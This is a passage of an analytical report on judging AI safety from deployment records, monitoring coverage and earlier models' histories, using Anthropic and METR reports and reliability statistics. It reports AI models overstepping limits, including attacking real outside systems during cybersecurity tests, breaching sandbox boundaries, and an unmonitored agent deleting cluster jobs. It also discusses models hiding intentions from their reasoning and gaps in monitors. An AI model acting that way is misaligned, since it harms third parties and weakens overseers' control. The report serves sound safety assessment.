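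Anthropic's earlier search missed the incident because the transcript was not among those searched. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, the logs of subordinate agents and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

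Finding all four again is modestly encouraging. By the calculation used for planted failures, four out of four puts the scan's sensitivity above 47% with 95% confidence, so it could still have missed about half of all such incidents. Even that 47% is generous, because Anthropic already knew what the four looked like when it designed the scan. The result also depends on how severe Anthropic required an incident to be before counting it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes further cases, including some in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some involved US government agency websites. Anthropic considers them much less severe and says they had minimal real-world impact.

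The two scans also give very different failure rates. The three incidents disclosed in July consisted of six runs, or about one in 23,500 of the transcripts scanned. The wider scan brought the total to seven runs among 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. The rate fell about 3,000-fold because the scan covered more transcripts, not because the models became safer. Most of the added transcripts probably came from work in which the model had no way to attack an outside system, and such transcripts are not operating exposure for this kind of failure. The seven runs are also not independent, because they all came from one partner's tests and all four Opus 4.7 runs mistook the same company for the target.

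METR agreed to investigate the incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, which the two sides could extend, with wide access to transcripts and to Anthropic's employees. It does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR did publish, is a separate and relatively lightweight review based only on the risk report that Anthropic had written for internal use. That review can't confirm that the scans found everything.

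### Whether the same could happen in ordinary use

Anthropic believes that this behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also checked the first three incidents against the safeguards in its products. Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three, and the classifier that approves or denies an agent's actions in its coding product would have stopped two.

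To study the behavior more systematically, Anthropic built a simulated version of the faulty test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs. Anthropic warned against taking these rates literally, because another AI system was steering each run and trying to provoke bad behavior, and because nobody knows how often the necessary conditions, such as an impossible task, arise in real use.

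The results are also hard to interpret. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. But Mythos 5 had said the same thing in the original incident, where it was wrong and had plenty of evidence against it. When Anthropic reran parts of that transcript with added signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

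The internal research model's decision to stop may also have been luck. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had backed down, it backed down again only about 5.5% of the time. Listing this run as a case of the model correcting itself would have overstated how reliably it does so.

One set of simulations suggests that the problem extends beyond cybersecurity. Anthropic gave the models ordinary software and data-engineering tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking the boundary of their restricted environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. In real use, people do give agents impossible tasks by accident, though presumably not often, and the agents would usually have less to attack than in these simulations.

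Outside testers found similar behavior by looking for it. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July, using several models that had their normal safeguards removed and were deliberately given internet access. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets on their own initiative. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and an OpenAI model took the other two. Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", mainly because of this test.

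This shows that Anthropic's tests before release missed a tendency that was easy to reproduce once people knew what to look for, but it doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use. Anthropic said it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real.

### How much developers examine

The incidents came from test transcripts, which a developer can keep and search. The next best-documented area is AI company employees' work with coding agents.

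OpenAI has reported that its monitoring of tens of millions of internal coding sessions produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. The monitoring covered 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, and the rest came mainly from unusual or local setups.

If there were 20 million independent sessions and the monitoring caught half of the most severe failures, the corrected bound would be 3/(2 × 10⁷ × 0.999 × 0.5), or about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per session. The 0.1% of sessions that weren't monitored hardly affect this number. The share of failures caught affects it far more, and if the monitoring caught only 1% of the most severe failures, the bound would rise to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. But the bound applies only to the sessions that OpenAI monitored, and the roughly 20,000 others are not a random sample.

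OpenAI also found that its monitoring had flagged everything employees reported independently, which is a useful check. If employees had reported 30 cases and the monitoring had flagged all 30, its chance of missing a similar case would be below about 10%. But employees can report only what they see, so the check provides little evidence about failures that are hard to spot, which may be the most worrying ones.

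Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes its monitoring of internal use in an appendix. According to the commentary on the report, the coverage varied greatly:

| Internal traffic | Share examined |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and outputs from common agent setups | all |
| Other reasoning and outputs involving tools | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls by common coding agents, with their full context | 25% |
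| Other traffic involving tools, with its full context | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

About half of the text that agents processed was examined with its full context at some point, and researchers manually reviewed about 50 cases a week.

With 25% coverage, it takes three failures before at least one is more likely than not to be examined, compared with about 350 at 0.2% coverage. Low coverage is therefore adequate for estimating how common a frequent problem is, but not for ruling out a rare one. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, dated August 31, that it had since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents.

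Sensitivity is harder to establish. Anthropic ran part of its August monitoring on the first three incidents and concluded that this monitoring would probably have missed the one involving Mythos 5 and caught the other two. Catching two out of three is consistent at 95% confidence with a sensitivity as low as 14%. Using 14% instead of 67% in the corrected formula makes the bound about five times as high. Anthropic had also already found these three incidents by other means. It said that additional monitoring aimed at such incidents was already running.

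An outsider who wants to calculate d needs both quantities, along with the amount of use in each category. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish a measure of how well they oversee the actions of agents, and that outside evaluators verify it. Published coverage would help with one of the two quantities, but estimating the other requires tests with known failures, preferably chosen by someone other than the people running the monitoring.

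### Harm that leaves no trace or appears late

Some failures leave no record. The commentary on Anthropic's risk report describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Neither logging nor monitoring covered that employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs running on the cluster. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

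An agent that had quietly copied a file instead would probably have gone unnoticed. When failures are detected only through the damage they cause, d is high for failures that visibly break something and close to zero for the rest. Such a record is therefore much better evidence about outages than about theft or sabotage.

Monitoring can also stop working without anyone realizing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from its contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had unfiltered access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the recording of flags. Anyone who counted flags over those months would have found none, and the uncorrected rule of three would have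 put the rate of dangerous exchanges below about one in 44 million, when the correct conclusion was that d had been zero.

Anthropic had kept transcripts, which made a later review possible. The review flagged 62 of them, excluding those from authorized testers, and found no evidence of concerning misuse. This was a lapse in guarding against misuse by people rather than a failure by a model, but the same reasoning applies to both. A detector's count of zero is evidence that nothing happened only if someone has confirmed that the detector was switched on, for example by sending it a planted case every day.

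Other harms happen outside the transcript. A model may write a program with a subtle security flaw that a criminal exploits a year later, or give plausible medical advice to someone who becomes ill and never returns to the conversation. Even an expert reading the transcript might not notice either failure. Finding them would take outside evidence, such as security reports or hospital records, and someone would have to connect it to the model.

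Harm can also build up across conversations, and examining a random tenth of them may detect much less than a tenth of such cases. The commentary reports that Anthropic had caught several attacks on its customers' systems only by looking across many requests over time. It was moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, which would reduce privacy for customers who had arranged for it to keep nothing.

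Delay reduces d even when every failure is eventually noticed. Suppose severe failures take seven months to surface, as the January incident did. An assessor reading the record at the end of one year would then see only those from the first five months. With constant use, the 385 effective conversations in the running example would shrink to about 160, and the bound would rise to 1.9%. If use had doubled every six months, more of the conversations would be too recent to count. The first five months would contain only 26% of the year's total, leaving about 100 effective conversations.

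An assessor can allow for delays in detecting failures by waiting, as long as the evidence survives. Anthropic was able to find a January incident in August because it still had the transcript. If transcripts had been deleted after 30 days, only the effects on the third party could have revealed the attack.

### Records that leave out the kind of failure

Even when people notice a failure, they may not record enough about it. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied operating records that list failures without stating their type. Their example is a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening when a planned maneuver is safe (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous one (a missed danger).

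In the paper's illustration, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and fails four times, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the record showed only the total number of failures, the number of missed dangers could be anything from zero to four. The 95% upper bound on the rate of missed dangers would be 6 × 10⁻⁵ with none, 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ with two and 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ with four.

Cautious assumptions may not make up for the missing detail. Salako and Muhammad extended conservative Bayesian inference to records of this kind and found that even a conservative use of such data may lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

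An assessor who doesn't know which type each failure was can become too confident, even about the total failure rate. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Suppose an assessor considers two kinds of monitor equally likely. The better kind fails 8 times in 100,000 decisions, and 95% of its failures are false alarms, while the other 5% are missed dangers. The worse kind fails 20 times in 100,000, and half of its failures are missed dangers. The assessor sees four failures in 50,000 decisions, which is the average for the better kind, and becomes 91% confident that the monitor is that kind. If the assessor then learns that two of the four failures were missed dangers, that confidence falls to 27%, because the better kind rarely misses dangers.

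Salako and Muhammad assumed that whatever events are on record are labelled correctly, but they described how hard it can be to assign the right label. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, which requires a model of how the other road users would have behaved. Developers of AI models have the same problem with actions that a safeguard blocked, because a blocked action might have been harmless or might have led to a severe failure.

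Anthropic had to revise a label of this sort within six weeks. In July it described its three incidents as closer to operational failures, on the grounds that Claude had believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September it concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the models had acted recklessly. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's statements alone. The number of known failures had not changed, but an assessor who had attributed them to faulty test equipment in July would have left them out of any count of the model's failures.

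## Deciding how much of an earlier model's record carries over

The running example now has about 385 effective high-stakes conversations, and so far we have assumed that one model held them all. But a provider may release several versions in a year. Suppose there were four, each in use for three months and equally popular. If only the latest version's record counts, about 96 effective conversations remain, and the bound rises to 3/96, or about 3.1%. With 100,000 high-stakes conversations a year, the record would be consistent with up to about 3,100 severe failures in the next year.

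Dividing by four assumes that related conversations are kept or dropped together, a simplification the example has used at every step. Either all the uses of a template were high-stakes or none were, the developer could notice either all of its failures or none, and now all of its uses belong to one version. If people instead kept using every template through all four versions, about six of each 25 related conversations would fall in the latest one. Losing the other 19 would reduce the effective sample size only slightly, because related conversations add little information to one another. By the design-effect formula, the effective sample size would be about 345 and the bound 8.7 × 10⁻³, so 96 is the more cautious figure for the sample size.

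### Which changes restart the count

Chambers takes the strict view that any changed parameter invalidates the record, so the count restarts with every version. A more lenient assessor would ask whether a particular change could have raised the rate of severe failure.

Changes to the weights are the hardest to judge. An engineer who edits one line of a conventional program can often trace what depends on it, but further training adjusts a great many weights at once, and nobody can determine the effect by inspecting them. In its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that even a small amount of fine-tuning (additional training of an existing model) can significantly affect how well a model's behavior matches its developer's intentions. It therefore expected to repeat at least some of its alignment tests for nearly every new model. The exception was a very small "patch"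 that used less than 5% of the original fine-tuning compute, and only if Anthropic had good reason to expect no substantial change in the relevant behavior. The second condition matters more, since a small amount of training can cause a large change.

Newer versions are not reliably better. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on alignment tests and slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview.

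Changing a model's instructions can greatly change its behavior, even though the weights stay the same. In Vaid's experiments, one added sentence made cheating much more common. Instructions can also improve behavior, and Anthropic dealt with most of the child-safety issues it found in Mythos 5 by updating the instructions that its own Claude app gives the model. A business that uses the same model with its own instructions would not automatically get that improvement, so the app's later record is weak evidence of how the business's product handles child safety.

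New tools change the effects a failure can have. The record of a model that could only draft emails provides no evidence of how often it would send them to the wrong person, so exposure for that failure starts at zero the day the model can send.

When safeguards change, how much of the record carries over depends on whether they were added or removed. If a provider adds a filter that only blocks dangerous outputs, the old record should mostly carry over, because the filter can stop failures but will rarely cause one, though it could by cutting off a conversation with someone in crisis. A record from a product with a filter doesn't carry over to a product without it. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are two configurations of one new model, according to Anthropic (2026), and Fable 5 has cyber classifiers that would have blocked the three incidents disclosed in July. Years of safe use of Fable 5 could therefore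 reveal little about cyberattacks by Mythos 5, whereas a clean record for Mythos 5 would be good evidence about Fable 5.

### What "no worse" adds to the record

An assessor who discards the earlier versions entirely is wasting evidence if the current version resembles them. Let p be the current version's failure rate, and suppose that p is at most k times the failure rate of the earlier versions. Their rate was then at least p/k. The three earlier versions supplied 289 of the 385 effective conversations, so the chance of a clean year is at most

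(1 − p)⁹⁶ × (1 − p/k)²⁸⁹

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/(96 + 289/k)

An earlier conversation therefore counts as 1/k of a current one.

| Assumption about the current version | Effective conversations | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| no worse than the earlier ones (k = 1) | 385 | 7.8 × 10⁻³ |
| at most twice as bad | 241 | 1.2 × 10⁻² |
| at most 10 times as bad | 125 | 2.4 × 10⁻² |
| at most 100 times as bad | 99 | 3.0 × 10⁻² |
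| no limit | 96 | 3.1 × 10⁻² |

The whole record counts if the current version is no worse than the earlier ones, even if the versions aren't identical. But an assessor can gain at most a factor of four here. The assumption matters far more when a fifth version comes out, because that version has no record of its own. The 385 earlier conversations would then give a bound of 7.8% if k were 10, and no bound without some limit on k.

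The assessor also has to be confident that the current version is no worse. A 2% doubt about this adds, in the worst case, to the doubt about the record itself. Being 95% confident overall then requires 97% confidence from the record, and the bound becomes 3.5/385, or 9.1 × 10⁻³. An assessor who is only 90% sure that the current version is no worse cannot reach 95% this way, and would do better to rely on the 96 conversations with the current version.

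In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced…*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed a general method. It uses conservative Bayesian inference to combine evidence of the old system's reliability with the assessor's confidence that the replacement is an improvement, and to draw a cautious conclusion consistent with both.

A good record for the old version can reduce confidence that the new one is no worse, which complicates combining the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a version is either reliable or unreliable, and that the assessor initially gives the old version a 50% chance of being reliable. If the old version is unreliable, the new one can't be worse. If the old version is reliable, there is a 20% chance that the new one is unreliable. The assessor's initial confidence that the new version is no worse is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8,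 or 90%. If a long clean record then convinces the assessor that the old version is reliable, that confidence falls to 80%, so continuing to use 90% would be too optimistic.

The argument for carrying over an earlier model's record has three preconditions. The old record must support its own bound, with known exposure and a known detection probability. The new version must face the same kinds of use, which is doubtful if people adopt it because it can do more. There must also be reasons to think the new version is no worse at avoiding the failure in question, such as knowledge of exactly what changed, tests run on both versions, or a replay of old traffic through the new model.

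Test results alone are an awkward way to meet the last requirement, because a developer with enough of them would no longer need the old record. Showing that the new version's failure rate is below 7.8 × 10⁻³ would take 385 realistic and independent high-stakes tests without a failure. The old record is useful only to the extent that the developer has some reason besides tests, such as an understanding of the change, to believe that failures haven't become more common.

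### Anthropic's argument from earlier models

Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage report on Opus 4.6 makes an informal argument of this kind. It considers a failure called a "coherent misaligned goal", which is a dangerous hidden goal that a model pursues consistently across many situations.

People had used the models before Claude Opus 4.6, including Claude Opus 4.5, very widely and sometimes in high-stakes work, and Anthropic's researchers and many outsiders had looked for misaligned goals in them. Anthropic reasoned that it would probably have seen warning signs if any of these models had been pursuing such a goal, and it had seen none. It concluded that its development process tends to produce models without such goals, at least when they resemble the earlier ones. Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 similar enough to Opus 4.5 in training and capabilities that a dramatic difference in alignment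 was unlikely, and it thought testing would probably have caught a smaller one.

The inference from past models to the training method and the inference from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 draw on different samples. The first has one observation per model. Even if ten models were independent and Anthropic knew for certain that none had a hidden goal, the 95% upper bound on the share of training runs that produce such a goal would be 26%. The second inference depends on how similar the two models are. Similarity between successive models strengthens the second inference but weakens the first, because near-copies are not independent trials of a training method.

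Anthropic called this "not a fully general form of argument" and said that nobody could use it to declare all future models safe in advance. It applies only when the predecessor had similar training, was not dramatically less capable, and has a clean record obtained with good visibility and active searching for problems. Anthropic also noted that if somebody deliberately corrupted a new model's training data, its alignment could differ substantially from its predecessor's, even with the same capabilities and training practices.

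The report lists developments that would put its conclusions in doubt unless Anthropic investigated further. One is a new model fine-tuned with at least five times as many reinforcement-learning episodes (scored practice tasks) as the previous covered model in significant use. Others are a pretraining gain equivalent to five times the compute, an improvement in reasoning comparable to three months of progress at the early-2025 rate, and a score above 60% on the test of secret side tasks, where Opus 4.6 scored 18%.

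Publishing numbers like these in advance is useful because it gives outsiders something to check. But the fivefold limit compares each model only with the one before it, so two successive fourfold increases would both pass, despite adding up to a sixteenfold increase. The limit on reasoning gains has less of this problem because Anthropic measures it against Opus 4.6 itself. The report also gives no evidence that alignment tends to hold up below a fivefold increase and fail above it. Outsiders cannot easily tell how close Opus 4.6 came to the fivefold limit. Anthropic said it had scaled up reinforcement learning "by a large factor" but withheld some details of how the model differs from Opus 4.5 to protect its intellectual property.

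### How the later reports use the argument

Anthropic repeated the section on earlier models in its company-wide risk report of February 2026, which also focused on Opus 4.6. The next model to get its own report was Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, the capability gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gaps between previous releases. Anthropic therefore gave the argument from earlier models less weight, but maintained that it still provided some evidence.

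The April version also put more emphasis on the premise that the earlier models could not reliably hide a misaligned goal across a large volume of use. This is a sensible fix, because a clean record means little if the model could have concealed its failures. But it makes the argument harder to apply to later models. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was more reliable than its predecessors at keeping its intentions out of its written reasoning. If models keep getting better at concealment, each model's clean record will be weaker evidence about its successor than the previous model's record was, however many conversations it covers.

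The April report also drops the numerical limits, including the fivefold threshold. Under the new report, Anthropic is likely to redo its analysis for any training run that could plausibly change its assessment of the risk. This standard is more flexible, and perhaps more realistic for a technology that changes so quickly, but outsiders can no longer use it to determine that a new model is too different for the earlier analysis to apply.

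"No worse" is ambiguous, because a model can misbehave less often than its predecessor and still cause severe harm more often. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released, yet judged it riskier than any earlier model because it was more capable and people used it more autonomously. For a safety claim, an assessor has to compare rates of severe failure, not rates of misbehavior.

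Faults carry over too. Like Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview sometimes took improper actions to get around obstacles in its tasks. An assessor who credits a new version with its predecessor's clean months should also count the predecessor's failures against it until there is evidence that the developer has fixed them.

Anthropic used the argument again in its August 2026 report, which covered Mythos 5 and an internal system called Model 2. It described Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but without a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that Model 2 was ahead by only about a month of normal progress on Anthropic's general capabilities index. But the gap was larger on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, where Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. That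 test seems more relevant to a claim about sabotage of research.

Mowshowitz agreed that pervasive, severe misalignment was very unlikely, but worried that Anthropic was reading too much into part of the argument from earlier models. He also noted that Anthropic had acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if the models were good at acting covertly.

Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), so the model may never have a public record. If it is never released, its operating exposure will come only from use inside the company, and the argument for its safety will have to depend more on tests, monitoring and its resemblance to other models.

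By then the earlier record was no longer entirely clean, since it included the break-ins during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic considered those actions misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models were trying throughout to solve the exercise they had been given. On that reading, the break-ins only slightly weaken the argument about hidden goals, but they count more heavily against the broader claim that earlier Claude models had caused no serious trouble.

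### METR's two judgments

METR examined the argument in March, when it reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* draws on confidential information about the changes in scale and training, and on METR's own measurements of the model's abilities. METR concluded that the changes were plausibly large enough that "we can't draw strong alignment assurance from Opus 4.5's behaviors".

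METR thought Opus 4.5's record deserved less weight than Anthropic gave it. It classed this as a minor issue, very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion, and still agreed with Anthropic's broader claim that current training practices were relatively unlikely to produce dangerous coherent goals.

An older model's clean record can give much less assurance about a new model, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an assessor initially thinks any given model from a developer has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal, and that widespread use would expose such a goal 80% of the time. After a clean record, the chance that the older model has a hidden goal falls to 0.02/0.92, or about 2%. Now suppose there is a 90% chance that the new model inherits the older model's status, good or bad, and a 10% chance that training has in effect started afresh. The chance that the new model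 has a hidden goal is then about 3%. If the chance of inheritance is only 50%, that figure rises to about 6%, and even certainty that the older model has no hidden goal could not bring it below 5%.

METR had been more comfortable carrying conclusions over when the change between models was smaller. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.1 fell within the scope of a report written mainly about Claude Opus 4, after Anthropic shared confidential details of how the two models differed. METR also cited experience with previous models as one reason to doubt that Opus 4 was engaging in significant misaligned reasoning without showing it. Its later skepticism about Opus 4.6 is consistent with this if Opus 4.6 differed more from Opus 4.5 than Opus 4.1 did from Opus 4. The public has to take much of that comparison on trust because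 the figures needed to settle it are confidential.

The other judgment in the March review concerns Opus 4.6's own record. Weeks of public use without major incidents or "dramatic new capability demonstrations" added to METR's confidence. This is consistent with its doubts about Opus 4.5, because public use of Opus 4.6 is direct evidence about that model and doesn't depend on showing that the two models are alike.

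The two halves of METR's statement deserve different weights. Public use is good evidence about capabilities, because many people try to get impressive results from a new model and want to publicize them, so a striking capability would probably be noticed. It also helped address one of METR's two main objections, which was that Anthropic had given very little evidence of an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself and had relied mainly on a small survey of its employees. A few weeks without a startling demonstration made it less likely that the survey had missed something large, although people may take months to find the best ways of using a model.

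The absence of major incidents is weaker evidence. If the period was about 30 days, the formula for joint failures gives an upper bound of 3/30 per day, or one event every ten days. High-stakes use probably grows slowly after a release, because organizations test a model before they depend on it. Some failures also take more than a few weeks to surface, like the January incident with an early version of the same model, which was missed at first. A model waiting for a rare opportunity would probably not have found one in that time.

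METR's other main objection was that the model might have recognized Anthropic's alignment tests as tests. Public use helps address this objection because real users aren't staging an evaluation, but it helps most with misbehavior that is common and easy to see. A modest increase in confidence seems justified, and METR did not report a larger one. Like any deployment record, this one also came too late to inform the release.

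A change in how people use a model can undermine a safety case even when the model stays the same. Anthropic listed conditions that would call its conclusions into question, and METR wanted it to add another major AI developer starting to use a Claude model at scale, since that developer's safeguards might be less thorough. A review can also go out of date because the developer has a newer model. In its updated review of another part of the February risk report, METR noted that neither the report nor the review applied to Mythos Preview.

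### What the rules require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) has a provision for "similarly safe or safer" models. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. To use the provision, a company first needs a safe reference model. This can be a model that has been through the code's full risk assessment, or one that was already on the market when the code appeared, if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

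The provider must then compare the new model with the reference model for each type of risk. It must not foresee any materially different way for harm to occur. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and there must be no known difference in design, behavior or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk. The provider must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty. If the new model qualifies, the provider can skip the independent outside evaluation that the code would otherwise require for that risk.

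This is a "no worse than" argument with a strict condition on capabilities. Mythos Preview would probably fail that condition relative to Opus 4.6 for any risk that depends on skill at software or hacking, however well it behaved. The requirements for the reference model's record are much looser. The provision sets no minimum amount of use and no detection probability, so a model that was on the market early can qualify partly because nobody has found a problem with it. If a problem emerges later, the reference model can lose its status, and the provider then has to find another reference or put the newer model through the full process.

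The "proven in use" rules in the engineering standard IEC 61508 let engineers rely on operating experience with a component instead of evidence that its developers followed the standard from the start. The component must have a clearly restricted and specified function, and the experience must concern a specific configuration. Past conditions of use must be the same as the intended ones or sufficiently close, and engineers must analyze and test the effect of any difference.

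A general-purpose AI model would fail the first of these requirements, because its appeal is its unrestricted function. A narrow product built on one, such as a tool that only sorts incoming maintenance reports, might pass if the provider froze the weights, instructions and safeguards. The standard's first edition was stricter about operating time. It excluded the time of any unit that had run for less than a year, and counted only operation in which all failures had been effectively detected and reported. By analogy, none of the four versions in the running example would contribute any operating time, since each was in use for only three months.

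## Calculating confidence when independence is in doubt

The latest version in the running example has 96 effective high-stakes conversations without a recorded severe failure, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3.1%. That figure accounts for known clusters but still assumes that the clusters are independent of one another. Conservative Bayesian inference includes doubt about this assumption in the calculation.

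### Stating only what an assessor can defend

A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, and a complete prior gives a probability to every possible range of failure rates. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues say in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that experts struggle to state even one or two points on such a distribution. Zhao and colleagues warn that filling the gaps with a convenient formula adds unjustified assumptions, which matter a great deal when the data contain few or no failures.

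Bishop and colleagues studied this problem after the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. The main protection software was originally supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence gave enough confidence in that figure. The regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000. At one stage, people seemed to argue that because they were reasonably confident in the stricter figure, they could treat the weaker one as true.

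To test that argument, suppose an expert will say only that they are 99% confident the failure rate is at most 0.0005. Many priors fit this statement. The most pessimistic one puts the 99% at exactly 0.0005 and the other 1% on a system that always fails, so the chance of failure on the next demand is

0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0105

The worst-case chance of failure, 0.0105, is 21 times the rate in which the expert was 99% confident. By the same method, an expert would need 99.91% confidence in a rate of one in 10,000 before treating a rate of one in 1,000 as true. A little testing greatly reduces the worst case, because a system that always fails would fail the first demand. After 50 demands without a failure, the worst-case chance of failure drops to 0.00057.

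Assessors often want to know something slightly different, which is how confident they can be that the failure rate is below a required bound b. Let ε be a stricter target that the developers aimed for, and θ the assessor's prior confidence that they achieved it. After n clean runs, a skeptic wants to find the prior that fits this belief and gives the least confidence in b. The skeptic places all of θ at exactly ε, where good systems are least likely to have produced a clean record. The remaining 1 − θ goes just above b, where bad systems are most likely to have produced one. Bayes' theorem then gives

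confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues applied this formula to self-driving cars. The required bound was the fatality rate of human drivers in the United States, about 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the target was a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who was initially 90% confident that the cars met the target would need 69 million miles without a fatality to become 95% confident that they met the bound, while one who was initially 10% confident would need 476 million. The standard calculation, which uses no prior beliefs, gives 275 million.

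Strong prior belief can therefore greatly reduce the amount of driving needed, but the assessor has to justify that belief, for example by verifying a simple backup system that can stop the car. The method also can't support a claim stricter than the target ε, however much the car is driven, because the assessor has expressed no belief about how likely the rates below ε are.

### A model of runs that may be correlated

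The formula above still assumes independence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, removed that assumption by using a model that the statistician Klotz published in 1973. It describes a sequence of runs with two numbers:

- x is the probability that any given run fails.
- λ is the probability that a run fails if the one before it failed.

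The chance of a failure straight after a success follows from these two. For the overall failure rate to stay at x, it has to be

q = x(1 − λ)/(1 − x)

A record of n clean runs needs one success at the start and then n − 1 successes that each follow a success, so its probability is

(1 − x)(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals x, a failure has no effect on the next run, and the expression reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is larger, failures come in bursts that average 1/(1 − λ) runs. For small x, n clean runs then carry about as much information as (1 − λ)n independent ones, the same kind of adjustment as an effective sample size. With λ = 0.9, for example, bursts average ten runs, and 1,000 clean runs carry about as much information as 100 independent ones.

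If λ is 1, every run repeats the first outcome. A clean record then has probability 1 − x however many runs it contains, so the runs after the first provide no further information.

An assessor doesn't know λ, but can state a probability φ that the runs are positively correlated. (Salako and Zhao also allow for negative correlation, where a failure makes another one less likely. It makes almost no difference when the record is clean.) The skeptic now puts all of φ on a system whose failure rate is just above b and whose λ is 1. As long as φ is no more than 1 − θ, the worst-case confidence is very nearly

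θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)ⁿ + φ(1 − b)]

The last term in the denominator does not contain n, so a longer record cannot reduce it.

### When a longer clean record lowers confidence

In Salako and Zhao's first example, an assessor is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands (ε = 10⁻⁵) and needs to show that it fails at most once in 10,000 demands (b = 10⁻⁴). Their second example is a reactor's protection software, which is simple enough that the assessor is 70% confident it contains no faults, so ε is zero. The table applies the formula to both examples, using invented values of φ.

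| Clean runs | First example, φ = 0 | First example, φ = 1% | First example, φ = 10% | Possibly fault-free, φ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% | 81% | 80% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 96% | 84% | 86% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 96% | 73% | 87.5% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 79% | 27% | 87.5% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3% | 0.03% | 87.5% |

If there is no doubt about independence, confidence rises toward certainty as runs accumulate. With a 10% doubt, confidence peaks at about 84% after 26,000 runs and then falls, and by 100,000 runs it is lower than before testing began. Even with a 1% doubt, confidence eventually falls to almost nothing.

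Confidence falls because even the system the assessor was hoping for would be unlikely to produce such a long failure-free record. A system that fails once in 100,000 independent runs has only about one chance in 22,000 of completing a million runs without a failure, while a bad system with perfectly correlated runs has a 99.99% chance. The correlation could have an ordinary cause, such as test inputs that were all easy or a checking program that doesn't detect failures.

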